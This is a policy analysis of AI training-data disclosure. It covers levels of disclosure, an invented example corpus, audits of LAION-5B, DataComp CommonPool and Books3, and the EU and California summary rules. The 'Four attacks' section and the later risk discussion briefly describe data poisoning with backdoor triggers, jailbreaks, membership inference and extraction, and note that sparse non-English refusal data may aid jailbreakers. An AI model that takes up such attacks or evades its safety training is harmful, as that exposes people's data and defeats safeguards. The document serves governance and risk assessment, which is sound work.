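# How much to disclose about AI training data without aiding privacy, poisoning and jailbreak attacks

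## What can be disclosed about training data, and who might misuse it

Large language models learn from text that their developers collect, mostly from the web. That text shapes what a model knows, which languages it handles and which passages it may repeat word for word. The composition of the training data means its sources, the share of training each one received, the languages and dates, the filters, and the stage at which each part was added. Most developers publish little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of companies that build general-purpose models, found that they were most opaque about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

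Authors want to know whether a developer copied their books, and regulators want to know whether the developer holds personal data unlawfully. Attackers could use some of the same facts. How much a disclosure helps them depends on what it reveals, which attack they are attempting, and who can read it.

### How a training corpus is built

The process is easiest to follow in a model whose developer published nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team started with 252.6 billion documents, dating up to the end of 2024. Filters removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages without English text, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Removing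 exact copies reduced the total to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages within documents, such as page headers, and left 9.7 billion. Fewer than 4 in every 100 documents survived, so readers would learn rather little about the training text from a list of sources alone.

The developer then decides how much of each source to use. These mixture weights can differ a good deal from each source's share of the available text. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different blends, tested them, fitted equations that predict test results from the blend, and chose the blend with the best predicted results. Common Crawl made up 87% of their available text but 76% of what they trained on. Computer code went from 1.5% to 6.9%, because the model trained on it about three times on average. Experiments like these cost money, which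 is one reason a commercial developer might keep its mixture weights private. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a small training run open to outside audit, uses a simpler method, weighting each source by its size on disk.

All of this belongs to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage is mid-training, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve particular skills. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture contained 100 billion tokens, more than half from sources that the team labels synthetic, meaning largely text that other models produced.

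Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. The model imitates sample answers, learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and practises on problems for which it receives a score. These datasets are tiny compared with the web crawl, but they include the safety training data, which teaches a model what to refuse and how to behave. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these stages when assessing whether a model's data is open. A developer who describes only the pretraining corpus leaves out the data that most directly affects the model's safeguards.

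### Five levels of disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures by what outsiders receive. Levels 1a and 1b consist of descriptions of the data, while levels 2a, 2b and 2c give some form of access to it.

An invented corpus makes the differences concrete. Suppose a company trains a model called Heron on two billion documents, each read once:

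| Source | Tokens | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from the company's own crawl | 700 billion | 70% |
| Computer code | 120 billion | 12% |
| News archives | 98 billion | 9.8% |
| Licensed books | 80 billion | 8% |
| Posts from a public forum for patients | 2 billion | 0.2% |

The company uses 400,000 sample conversations for post-training. Of these, 30,000 teach Heron to refuse harmful requests, and 28,500 of the 30,000 are in English.

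At level 1a, dataset information, the company describes the dataset's contents and how it processed them. Heron's description might state that the corpus holds about a trillion tokens from websites, code, news, books and online forums, that it includes copyrighted works and personal information, and that the company removed duplicates and masked email addresses. The table above and a list of every website with its token count would both count as level 1a. The scheme classifies the kind of information but doesn't specify how detailed it must be, so two disclosures at the same level can differ greatly in how useful they are to a rights holder or an attacker.

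Level 1b, supply chain information, covers where the data came from and on what terms. A reader would learn that Heron's crawler ran from January to June 2026, that two publishers licensed the books, that the forum's owner sold its archive without asking the members, and what rates a contractor paid the 150 people who wrote the conversations. Hardly any of this leaves a trace in the model. As Shen and colleagues point out, people can't find out by questioning a model whether those whose data was used consented, or whether a company reported its annotators' pay correctly.

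Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 is an example of this descriptive kind of disclosure. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It names the company's crawler, gives the collection period as March 2024 to July 2026, and confirms that the company licensed some data and trained on chats from users who allowed it. It describes the crawled sites by type (technical documentation, reference sites, math sites) without naming them, and it does not give the share of data from each source. EU law now requires summaries like this one. The AI Accountability Lab's survey *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 of them and could find none for 46 models.

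With level 2a, membership access, an outsider submits a document and receives a yes or no. A novelist can paste in a chapter and learn that Heron's corpus contains it. A forum member can do the same with their old post about a diagnosis, and so can their employer. The answer depends on what counts as a match, since the corpus may contain a review that quotes a page of a novel but not the novel itself. Shen and colleagues note that the method works better for longer, more distinctive passages, and that a looser version could accept keywords or approximate matches.

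Level 2b, subset access, means the company discloses part of the data itself. It might hand over 10,000 documents drawn at random. Heron's 20 million forum posts are short, so they make up 1% of the documents but only 0.2% of the tokens, and about 100 of them would appear in the sample, each readable in full. An auditor can use such a sample to estimate what the whole corpus contains. The company could also meet level 2b by handing over only the code in the corpus, which was already public, but then the auditor would have no reason to suspect that the forum was included.

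Level 2c is full access, meaning all two billion documents and all 400,000 conversations, or everything from one or more stages of training. A holder of the complete data can search it, sample it and count it, so 2c also provides 2a, 2b and much of 1a. It does not provide 1b, because the files don't record what the contractor paid, whether the patients agreed, or which pages the filters discarded. The five levels are therefore not strictly cumulative. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3's data at this level. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the text, which Zingg and colleagues consider a weaker form of release because the pages can change or disappear.

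A disclosure at any level can also be false or incomplete. If Heron's developer published the whole corpus except the forum posts, an outsider could perhaps confirm that the published documents went into training. Finding the omission would be much harder, because the outsider would have to think of testing for forum posts.

### Four attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by what the attacker is trying to break. Four of these attacks matter most for training data.

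In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given record was in its training data. Models tend to predict text they trained on a little better than comparable new text, and the attacker looks for that difference. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, if the dataset comes from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record is in it reveals their diagnosis.

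Extraction gets a model to output text or images that it memorised in training. An attacker might supply the opening of a passage, collect what the model writes next, and then use membership inference to pick out the outputs that are probably real training text. Both attacks threaten the confidentiality of the data without changing the model.

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker places material where a developer will collect it for training, so that the trained model misbehaves. The misbehaviour may be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a trigger such as an odd phrase, so ordinary testing can easily miss it. Poisoning threatens the model's integrity, because the model no longer does what its developer built it to do.

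A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent, such as answering a request it would normally refuse. The attacker does not need to influence the training data. Vassilev and colleagues put jailbreaks in a separate category, misuse enablement, but the categories overlap because a poisoner can plant a backdoor whose trigger phrase works as a jailbreak.

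Some disclosures make an attack unnecessary. The employer who can submit a membership query to Heron's developer doesn't need membership inference, and anyone who can download the corpus doesn't need to extract it from the model. Disclosure can therefore breach confidentiality by itself, whereas with poisoning and jailbreaks it can only help someone who still has to carry out the attack.

### Readers and attackers

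Five kinds of reader might receive a disclosure. The public includes journalists, customers and competitors. A rights holder, such as a novelist or a photo agency, mostly wants answers about particular works. An accredited researcher has passed some form of vetting and accepted rules on using the data. A regulator can demand documents and punish false ones, and a court can order the parties to a case to hand over evidence and can limit who sees it. These readers differ in how much they need to know and in what happens if they misuse the disclosure. A researcher can lose access and a party that defies a court can face sanctions, but nobody can recall a file that the public has downloaded.

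Zingg and colleagues distinguish several adversaries. A user of the model can influence it only through inputs, but can attempt jailbreaks, extraction and membership inference. An outside poisoner can post material on public sites, but controls very little of a model's training data and cannot tell whether or when a developer will collect the planted pages. They also consider a malicious insider and a dishonest developer. Publication gives these two little or nothing new, because the developer already knows the data's composition and the insider may well know the relevant parts. The case for secrecy therefore rests mainly on the model user and the outside poisoner.

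A poisoner and a user looking for jailbreaks would want different things from Heron's documents. The crawl dates might help the poisoner guess when the next crawl will start. The user would care more about the refusal examples, of which only 1,500 are in languages other than English. Anyone can read a public disclosure, including both of them.

### Added risk

Publishing a fact that would interest an attacker may do no harm, because the attacker may already know it or manage well enough without it. The same problem arose in the debate over releasing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging such releases by their marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what closed models or existing technology such as web search already pose. The equivalent for training data is added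 risk, which is what an attacker can do with a disclosure but not without it.

When an attack's success rate can be measured, the risk added by a disclosure is *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₀ is the probability that the attack succeeds without the disclosure and *p*₁ is the probability that it succeeds with it. The ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ can mislead. A rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 is tenfold but adds only 9 successes per 100,000 attempts, while a rise from 40% to 60% is only 1.5-fold but adds 20 successes per 100 attempts. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) similarly warns that, in official statistics, a large relative increase in risk may not be a major concern if the absolute risk is very low.

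However, absolute risk is a poor guide on its own. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), most of them at the US Census Bureau, compared three approaches in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*. The absolute measure is the attacker's chance of success after a release. The before-and-after comparison measures how much the release changes what the attacker believes. The missing-record comparison measures how much the release would differ if one person's record were missing from the data. No approach met all of their requirements, but the missing-record comparison met the most and the absolute measure the fewest. An absolute measure can count what an attacker could already guess as risk from the release. The missing-record comparison suits statistics about people, but it is little use for a fact like the date of a crawl, which concerns no single record. Added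 risk is closest to the before-and-after comparison, and should be considered alongside the absolute figure.

Assessing the risk a disclosure adds is mostly a matter of establishing the baseline, meaning what an attacker could already do without it. Naming Heron's crawler adds almost nothing if the crawler identifies itself to every site it visits, since site owners can read the name in their server logs. The language counts for the refusal examples are less clear-cut. They might save an attacker some effort, but very little if trying the same request in 50 languages costs a few dollars. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps that Kapoor and colleagues recommend: specify the threat, establish the existing risk and the existing defences, give evidence of the marginal risk, ask how hard it would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.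 Few studies do this. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that past work had not clearly assessed the marginal risk in most of them, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with a baseline.

Comparing each disclosure only with what is already public can miss the risk that builds up across releases. A developer could publish one more table every year, find each one harmless by that test, and end up releasing a set of tables that nobody would have approved as a whole. Jarmin and colleagues therefore insist that an agency assess the cumulative effect of everything it publishes from the same source, since quantity, granularity and precision all add to the risk. The remedy is to measure the whole set of disclosures, as well as the newest one, against what attackers would know if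 the developer had published nothing.

Accountability does not always require the most revealing level of disclosure. Heron's novelist needs a yes or no about one book, which doesn't require publishing 20 million posts by patients. An auditor checking how well the corpus represents patients needs to see some of those posts, but can do so without putting them on the web. Each purpose therefore requires deciding which level of disclosure, to which reader, provides accountability at an acceptable added risk.

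## What outsiders need to know to hold developers to account

Campaigners and lawmakers usually defend the disclosure of training data on the grounds that governments, researchers and rights holders can demand more of a company if they know what went into its model. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls this a common assumption in AI governance and notes that California and the European Union have both passed laws that reflect it.

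The argument holds only if the disclosure contains the right facts, somebody can use them, and developers then change what they do.

The laws grew partly out of earlier proposals for documenting datasets. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, written records of how and why someone made a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. In the same year Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed a Dataset Nutrition Label, modelled on food labels, to help developers avoid incomplete or biased training data. Both proposals call for descriptions of the data, as the laws now do.

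### What each purpose requires

Shen and colleagues list 14 things someone might want to find out or check, group them under five purposes, and give the least disclosure needed for each. The table sorts them by whether a description is enough. At levels 1a and 1b, developers describe the data and its supply chain. At 2a they answer whether specific items are in the data, at 2b they disclose part of the data, and at 2c they disclose all of it.

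| Purpose | A description is enough to | Access to the data is needed to |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | learn whether the data includes personal information (1a, 1b); choose a product that does not use it (1a) | find out whether one's own name or likeness is included (2a) |
| Data quality | learn how varied the sources are (1a, 1b); learn how the developer cleaned the data (1a, 1b); judge whether to trust predictions about someone like oneself (1a, 1b) | check how well the data represents a population (2b or 2c) |
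| Copyright and terms of use | learn whether the developer licensed the data (1b); learn whether it respected other services' terms of use (1b) | find out whether a particular work is included (2a) |
| Benchmark contamination | learn whether the developer removed test questions (1a) | look for particular test questions (2a) |
| Data workers | choose products whose makers paid workers fairly (1b); check for forced or child labour (1b) | (nothing listed) |

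Benchmark contamination means that the training data included questions from a test later used to evaluate the model, so the score may exaggerate the model's ability.

Ten of the 14 items need only a description. The other four concern either something specific in the data (a person, a book, a test question) or the make-up of the data as a whole. For example, a novelist who reads that a corpus includes copyrighted books still doesn't know whether it includes their own.

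Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the mismatch between a policy's goals and the disclosures it requires. Lawmakers cite privacy and copyright as reasons for disclosure, but Shen and colleagues found that no current policy required membership access, the minimum people would need to find out whether a developer had used their data or work.

AB 2013, a California law on disclosing the data used to train generative AI, took effect in 2026. One legislative committee argued that Californians needed to know what data had gone into a product to make informed purchases, and another hoped the law would ease privacy and copyright problems. Opponents said the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets. Lawmakers then replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a range. *Can California force AI companies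 to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of their drawings. The summary may give them a dataset source and a collection period to investigate, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

For most of the items in the table, a description is enough for the public if it is honest, but at least one reader may need to see more in order to vouch for it. Shen and colleagues also considered how someone could check each disclosure, and found that a regulator might need to see the training data to confirm even a statement about whether it contains personal information.

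For some concerns, such as unfair decisions, outsiders would often learn more by testing the model than by seeing even the whole dataset. Regulators ask about data quality largely to prevent models from treating people unfairly, but developers can give extra weight in training to groups that appear rarely in the data. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model.

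### Three audits and the access they needed

Three audits of public datasets give a way to test the table, by asking whether each auditor could have managed with less access.

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions, which the non-profit LAION compiled and published. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for child sexual abuse images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the methods. Thiel used hash matching, which compares a short code computed from an image with the codes of abuse images that child protection organisations have already identified. To find abuse images not yet identified, Thiel also looked for close neighbours of known images and used classifiers, which are models that sort images into types. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's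 *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse images. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports a search of more than 32 million entries. The search found 3,226 suspected CSAM images, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

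LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. According to LAION (2024), the organisation then compared its links and images with about 16 million codes from child protection organisations and a further list from Thiel, and removed the 2,236 links that matched. It considers that number an upper limit on links to abuse images known to those organisations, since many of the links had probably stopped working. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version to people who stated their affiliation and agreed to use it for research. LAION could do the matching quickly because it had computed codes for its images in early 2023 to defend against data poisoning.

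A sample would have been no use for this audit, because the validated images made up only about 1 in 5.8 million of the links. A random 0.1% of the dataset would have contained one of them on average. Thiel could in principle have found the known images through membership access, if it had accepted image codes as queries. LAION's clean-up worked in much the same way, by comparing lists of codes without opening any of the images. But finding images that nobody had yet identified required searching the whole dataset, so Thiel needed level 2c.

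Outsiders could find the links in the dataset but couldn't tell from it what LAION had known about them. 404 Media found evidence of that in public chats on LAION's Discord server, where the organisation's leaders had discussed the possibility of collecting such images as early as 2021. LAION says that it filtered for them before release and that some got through. Orr objects that current disclosure laws leave the practices, standards and rationales behind a dataset hidden. Those can matter a good deal in judging whether a developer was careless or unlucky.

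DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, is a similar list of 12.8 billion images and captions. Its creators warned in the datasheet that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". They also recorded the position of every face they detected, so that the download software could blur it. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) investigated how much personal information the dataset contained and how well the blurring worked. They obtained a random 0.1% of the entries, used software to read the text in the images and flag possible personal information, and checked the flagged images by hand.

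They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. A keyword search for résumés and cover letters produced 3,634 images that they could still download. Of these, 805 were legible and did not look fake, and they matched 168 to people with a public presence online. From this they estimated that the full dataset held between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. They consider this a lower bound because the keyword search would have missed some résumés and some of the people may have had no public profile. In a separate check of 100,000 images, they found 854 with human faces where the blurring tool had detected none, which implies at least 100 million such images across the dataset.

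A random sample (level 2b) was enough for this audit because the material was much more common than the validated abuse images in LAION-5B. The résumés were roughly 75 times as common, and the unblurred faces were far more common still. The datasheet was accurate but couldn't replace the sample, because it contained a warning about sensitive data but no figures for how much there was or how many faces the blurring had missed.

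The study drew press coverage, including MIT Technology Review's *Major AI training data set contains millions of examples of personal data*. Hong and colleagues also used it to argue that EU law protects this material as personal data even though it came from public web pages. By then, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any popular commercial model had been trained on CommonPool, because companies often don't disclose their training data.

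Books3 is a collection of pirated e-books that Meta, Bloomberg and others used to train language models. In 2023 the journalist and programmer Alex Reisner obtained a copy containing more than 191,000 books. The file was long runs of text, so Reisner had to extract authors and titles before anyone could look up a name. Reisner announced the resulting public search tool in The Atlantic's *These 183,000 Books Are Fueling the Biggest Fight in Publishing and Tech*. Users soon found books by Peter Carey, Helen Garner and other Australian writers, and the Australian Society of Authors protested.

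Sarah Silverman and other authors were already suing Meta over Books3, and more than 10,000 writers had signed a letter asking AI companies for compensation. According to *The Battle Over Books3 Could Change AI Forever*, the Authors Guild was also talking with the makers of The Pile, the larger text collection that includes Books3, about a licensed version. The search tool let authors learn whether the dispute concerned their own books, but as Shen and colleagues point out, disclosure won't protect creators if the law allows developers to train on copyrighted work without permission.

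The tool gave authors membership access, level 2a, but Reisner could build it only by obtaining the whole collection. It also covered only one source, and in Literary Hub's *Alex Reisner on Covering Books3 and Fighting Piracy*, Reisner warned that authors missing from the database could not assume their work was safe. Court documents later supported his warning. Reisner (2025) reported that Meta employees had turned to Library Genesis, a pirate library that now holds more than 7.5 million books, and The Atlantic published a second search tool. In Literary Hub's *How is Meta Getting Its Hands on Advance Digital Galleys to Train*, one writer recalled getting no results in 2023, which was correct for Books3 but did not cover Meta's other sources. A developer could run a membership tool that covers everything a model trained on, which outsiders can't do with only one dataset.

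### Tracing a problem with a short description

A short description can be very useful for tracing a problem from a dataset to the models trained on it, or back to the dataset's sources.

Outsiders could connect Thiel's audit to Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, image generators with millions of users, because their developers had all disclosed that they trained on parts of LAION-5B, as Hong and colleagues note. The developers did not have to hand over any data. Outsiders could not make the same connection for developers who had not named their sources. Fortune (2023) reported that many other image generators derived from LAION's data in some way, but that it was not always clear which ones.

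Amazon's reports to NCMEC show the harm of not saying where data came from. The company scans public web data for known abuse images before it trains models. In a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon said it had detected 1,098,047 possible instances in 2025, removed them before training and reported them. It didn't say where the images had come from, and claimed it could not provide further details. NCMEC considered the reports "inactionable", according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported officials' concern that the missing information could keep police from finding perpetrators and protecting victims.

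The web address of each image would have been supply chain information (level 1b). NCMEC did not need access to Amazon's training data, and Amazon did not need to publish the addresses, which would have risked leading offenders to the images. A modest disclosure to NCMEC alone would have been more useful here than a detailed public one.

Even a definition of the "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form would have helped because, as Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn explains, companies mean different things when they tick it. For six months, news coverage treated the reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, but none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images.

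Descriptions also help the people who build models, which was one aim of the nutrition label. Information about datasets' origins and permitted uses often gets lost when developers combine them, according to MIT News's coverage of an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets. Someone may then train a model on data that was not meant for its task.

### Who can use the facts

Most people will never read a disclosure about training data, and few of those who do could act on it. Shen and colleagues compare such disclosures with those for US home loans, where borrowers face 50 different forms that overwhelm them without curbing predatory lending. A complete account of a model's data would probably overwhelm the average customer too.

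Customers don't have to read disclosures themselves, because journalists, academics and non-profits can do it for them. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for these intermediaries, and the three audits support this recommendation. Thiel needed lists of codes from child protection organisations, and Hong and colleagues needed a team to annotate images by hand. Reisner had to turn raw text into a catalogue, which an author could then search by typing in a name.

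However, publishing a dataset doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software to detect nudity, became available for download in June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later examined it and found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse material or other harmful images of minors. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it, according to the centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. After the centre issued a removal notice, the images disappeared from the site that had distributed them.

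Auditors also have to decide whom to tell first. LAION complained that it had learned of Thiel's findings from a journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. It argued that earlier notice, which is standard practice for security flaws, would have let it act sooner. The complaint doesn't weaken the findings, but a disclosure policy could prevent late notice by giving auditors a confidential way to report what they find.

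### Whether developers change what they do

Shen and colleagues use the term "impact gap" for the distance between disclosing information and changing developers' practices or public understanding. One obstacle is that people may not understand what developers disclose. Another is that customers who dislike what they read may have no alternative, because developers commonly train on as much of the internet as they can, and every model good at writing news may need copyrighted articles.

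Developers can also respond by changing the disclosure instead of the data. Shen and colleagues give the example of US rules on sesame, an allergen. More products began to list it as an ingredient, because manufacturers were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting it than for leaving it out. An AI developer could state that its data may include copyrighted works and personal information, whether or not it had checked. The developer would risk little by saying this, and an author would learn almost nothing from it.

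Still, developers have changed course after audits, sometimes without pressure from customers. According to Fortune, Google decided in 2022 not to release Imagen to the public after an audit of its LAION training data found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. LAION withdrew its own dataset within a day of learning of Thiel's report.

Models already trained on the data stayed available for longer. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which the Stanford researchers had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed on a major download site for another eight months. Runway removed it in August 2024, days after a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley asked why it was still there. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway described the removal as a planned retirement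 of old models, so the audit may not have been the cause. Thiel praised LAION's clean-up but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" still able to produce abuse images.

Audits could also make developers more secretive. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and a company holding the same links in a private dataset would have faced no such scrutiny. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit might lead developers to disclose less for fear of legal risk, though they point out that many companies were already disclosing little. LAION argues instead that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them and help fix them. Both points are reasonable, but while disclosure is voluntary, the most open developers bear most of the burden of being audited. A legal duty on all developers to disclose would spread that burden more fairly, as long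 as it required enough detail for an audit.

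## What a "sufficiently detailed summary" contains in law and in practice

The European Union and California both require developers to describe their training data publicly, but neither requires them to open it to an audit. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, and California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary". Both phrases are vague, so what outsiders learn depends largely on how regulators interpret them and how much effort developers make.

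### The EU template

The EU duty applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including developers who release their models openly. New models have needed a summary since 2 August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to publish one. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum that developers must publish.

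| Subject | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges for each type of data (text, images, audio, video) |
| Dates and languages | The latest month of collection, whether training on new data continues, and the languages covered |
| Public datasets | The name of each dataset that exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used in training, with a link; a general description of the rest |
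| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and the types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the first and last month of collection, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, from which services, and the types of data |
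| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any, the types of data, and the models that generated it |
| Other sources | A narrative description |
| Processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and to remove illegal content |

The size ranges are broad. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Heron, the invented model with a trillion training tokens, falls in the middle range, as would a model trained on 2 billion tokens or 9 trillion. The middle range is 1 million to 1 billion for images, and 10,000 to 1 million hours for audio and video. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 gives the top range for both text and images.

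The 3% threshold for public datasets can let a developer leave a large collection unnamed. If a developer uses 1 trillion tokens of public text datasets, it has to name only those with more than 30 billion tokens. Books3, which contains 191,000 pirated books, would come to about 25 billion tokens if the average book had 130,000. The developer could therefore describe its contents in general terms without naming it. However, the template forbids splitting a dataset to get below the threshold.

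Rights holders probably have most to gain from the list of scraped domains, because it is the only item that identifies particular websites. If Heron's crawler had collected pages from 3 million domains, the company would have to name 300,000 of them, but it wouldn't have to say how much text came from each. The list would probably include a news site but not a novelist's personal site. Small and medium-sized firms have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

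The domain list covers only what the developer scraped or had someone scrape for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer who took all its web text from there would name the archive and link to it without listing any domains. Outsiders could still look up the sites in the archive if they knew which edition the developer used.

The template covers every stage of training, including post-training, but requires little detail about the later stages. Heron's developer could describe its 400,000 sample conversations in a few sentences, without giving the number or languages of the 30,000 that teach the model to refuse. The section on processing covers removing illegal material, but not selecting data to make a model more capable. A developer could therefore discard most of its web documents, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, without reporting it in that section.

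A developer also does not have to disclose the exact mix of sources, so the table of Heron's shares could stay private. The template requires only descriptions of the data or its supply chain (levels 1a and 1b). The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a domain missing from the list.

### Trade secrets, not security, set the limits

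The AI Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed" and takes account of trade secrets. The European Commission applied this to each kind of source separately. It asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the contracts, and for more about public datasets because they are already public. For scraped data, it asks for a partial list of domains as a compromise. It left out the exact data mix to protect commercially sensitive information about how developers select data and train on it.

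The reasoning about licensed data does not hold for people outside the contract. For example, the sale of Heron's patient forum archive might never become public. Heron's developer could then describe the archive as text containing personal data, without naming the forum. If the developer had scraped the same posts, the forum's domain would almost certainly have been on the list, because the posts amount to 2 billion tokens. A developer can therefore disclose less by buying data than by scraping it.

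The notice never mentions poisoning, extraction, membership inference or jailbreaks. The Commission treats personal data as a reason for disclosure, because a summary may help people exercise their data protection rights. It mentions illegal content because a model might reproduce it. The Commission received more than 430 responses to its first consultation and later considered comments from 111 stakeholders. However, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) observe in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the final drafting took place behind closed doors, and they could not establish why the template includes some fields and not others. The drafters may have discussed security, but the published text gives no sign of it.

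Competitors and attackers would often want different facts. A competitor would probably gain most from Heron's mixture weights, which the template lets the company keep private. A poisoner might care more about which sites the crawler visits and when, and the template makes developers publish some information about both. Limits meant to protect trade secrets may also keep useful facts from attackers, but the facts left in the summary aren't necessarily safe to publish.

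### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022 and available to Californians, including free ones. According to Popular AI, it exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but not small companies or openly released models.

The law lists twelve topics. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, describe the kinds of data and give the number of data points. They must also disclose whether the datasets include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether the data was bought or licensed. The other four topics are cleaning and processing, the collection period, the date of first use, and synthetic data.

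As written, some of this goes further than the EU template. For example, California has no 3% threshold for naming a public dataset and no separate rule that lets developers withhold the names of private ones. But the law provides no standard form, and it does not specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. As of January 2026, the state's attorney general had issued no guidance.

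Developers have kept their answers general. OpenAI grouped the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material, data from partners and information from users, and said it began collecting data around 2018. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also listed broad categories, including public internet data and third-party material. An author could learn from these documents that a company probably trained on web text, but could have guessed that without them.

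Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what a law requires companies to disclose and what anyone can make them disclose accurately. They found AB 2013 weak in this respect. It names no enforcement agency, so the attorney general would probably have to act under California's Unfair Competition Law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. AB 2013 also sets no standard form, which makes compliance hard to monitor. California's earlier rules on privacy disclosures had the same flaw, and critics called the results "functionally useless".

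Private lawsuits are unlikely to close the gap. An author who sued under the Unfair Competition Law would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, not by the training itself, and could not collect civil penalties. Shen and colleagues add that an honest summary can expose a developer to copyright or privacy claims worth far more than the penalty for staying silent. A developer might therefore rationally break the disclosure law. The state has at least shown some interest in enforcing it, since its Justice Department has requested money to do so, according to Popular AI.

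### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company is quoted as calling AB 2013 a regime that "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops its models. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. It made three constitutional claims.

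xAI's trade secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property if their owner reasonably expected to keep them confidential. Sokhansanj notes that this condition could help xAI because AB 2013 covers models released before California passed it, when developers could not have known they would have to describe the data. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. If the state accepts those as sufficient, xAI would probably have to show why its own would reveal more.

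California can best defend the law against xAI's trade secret claim by requiring very little disclosure, but a summary vague enough to contain no trade secrets may also contain little that an author or auditor can use. xAI, for its part, needs the law it is challenging to require a lot. In its reply on appeal, the company argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

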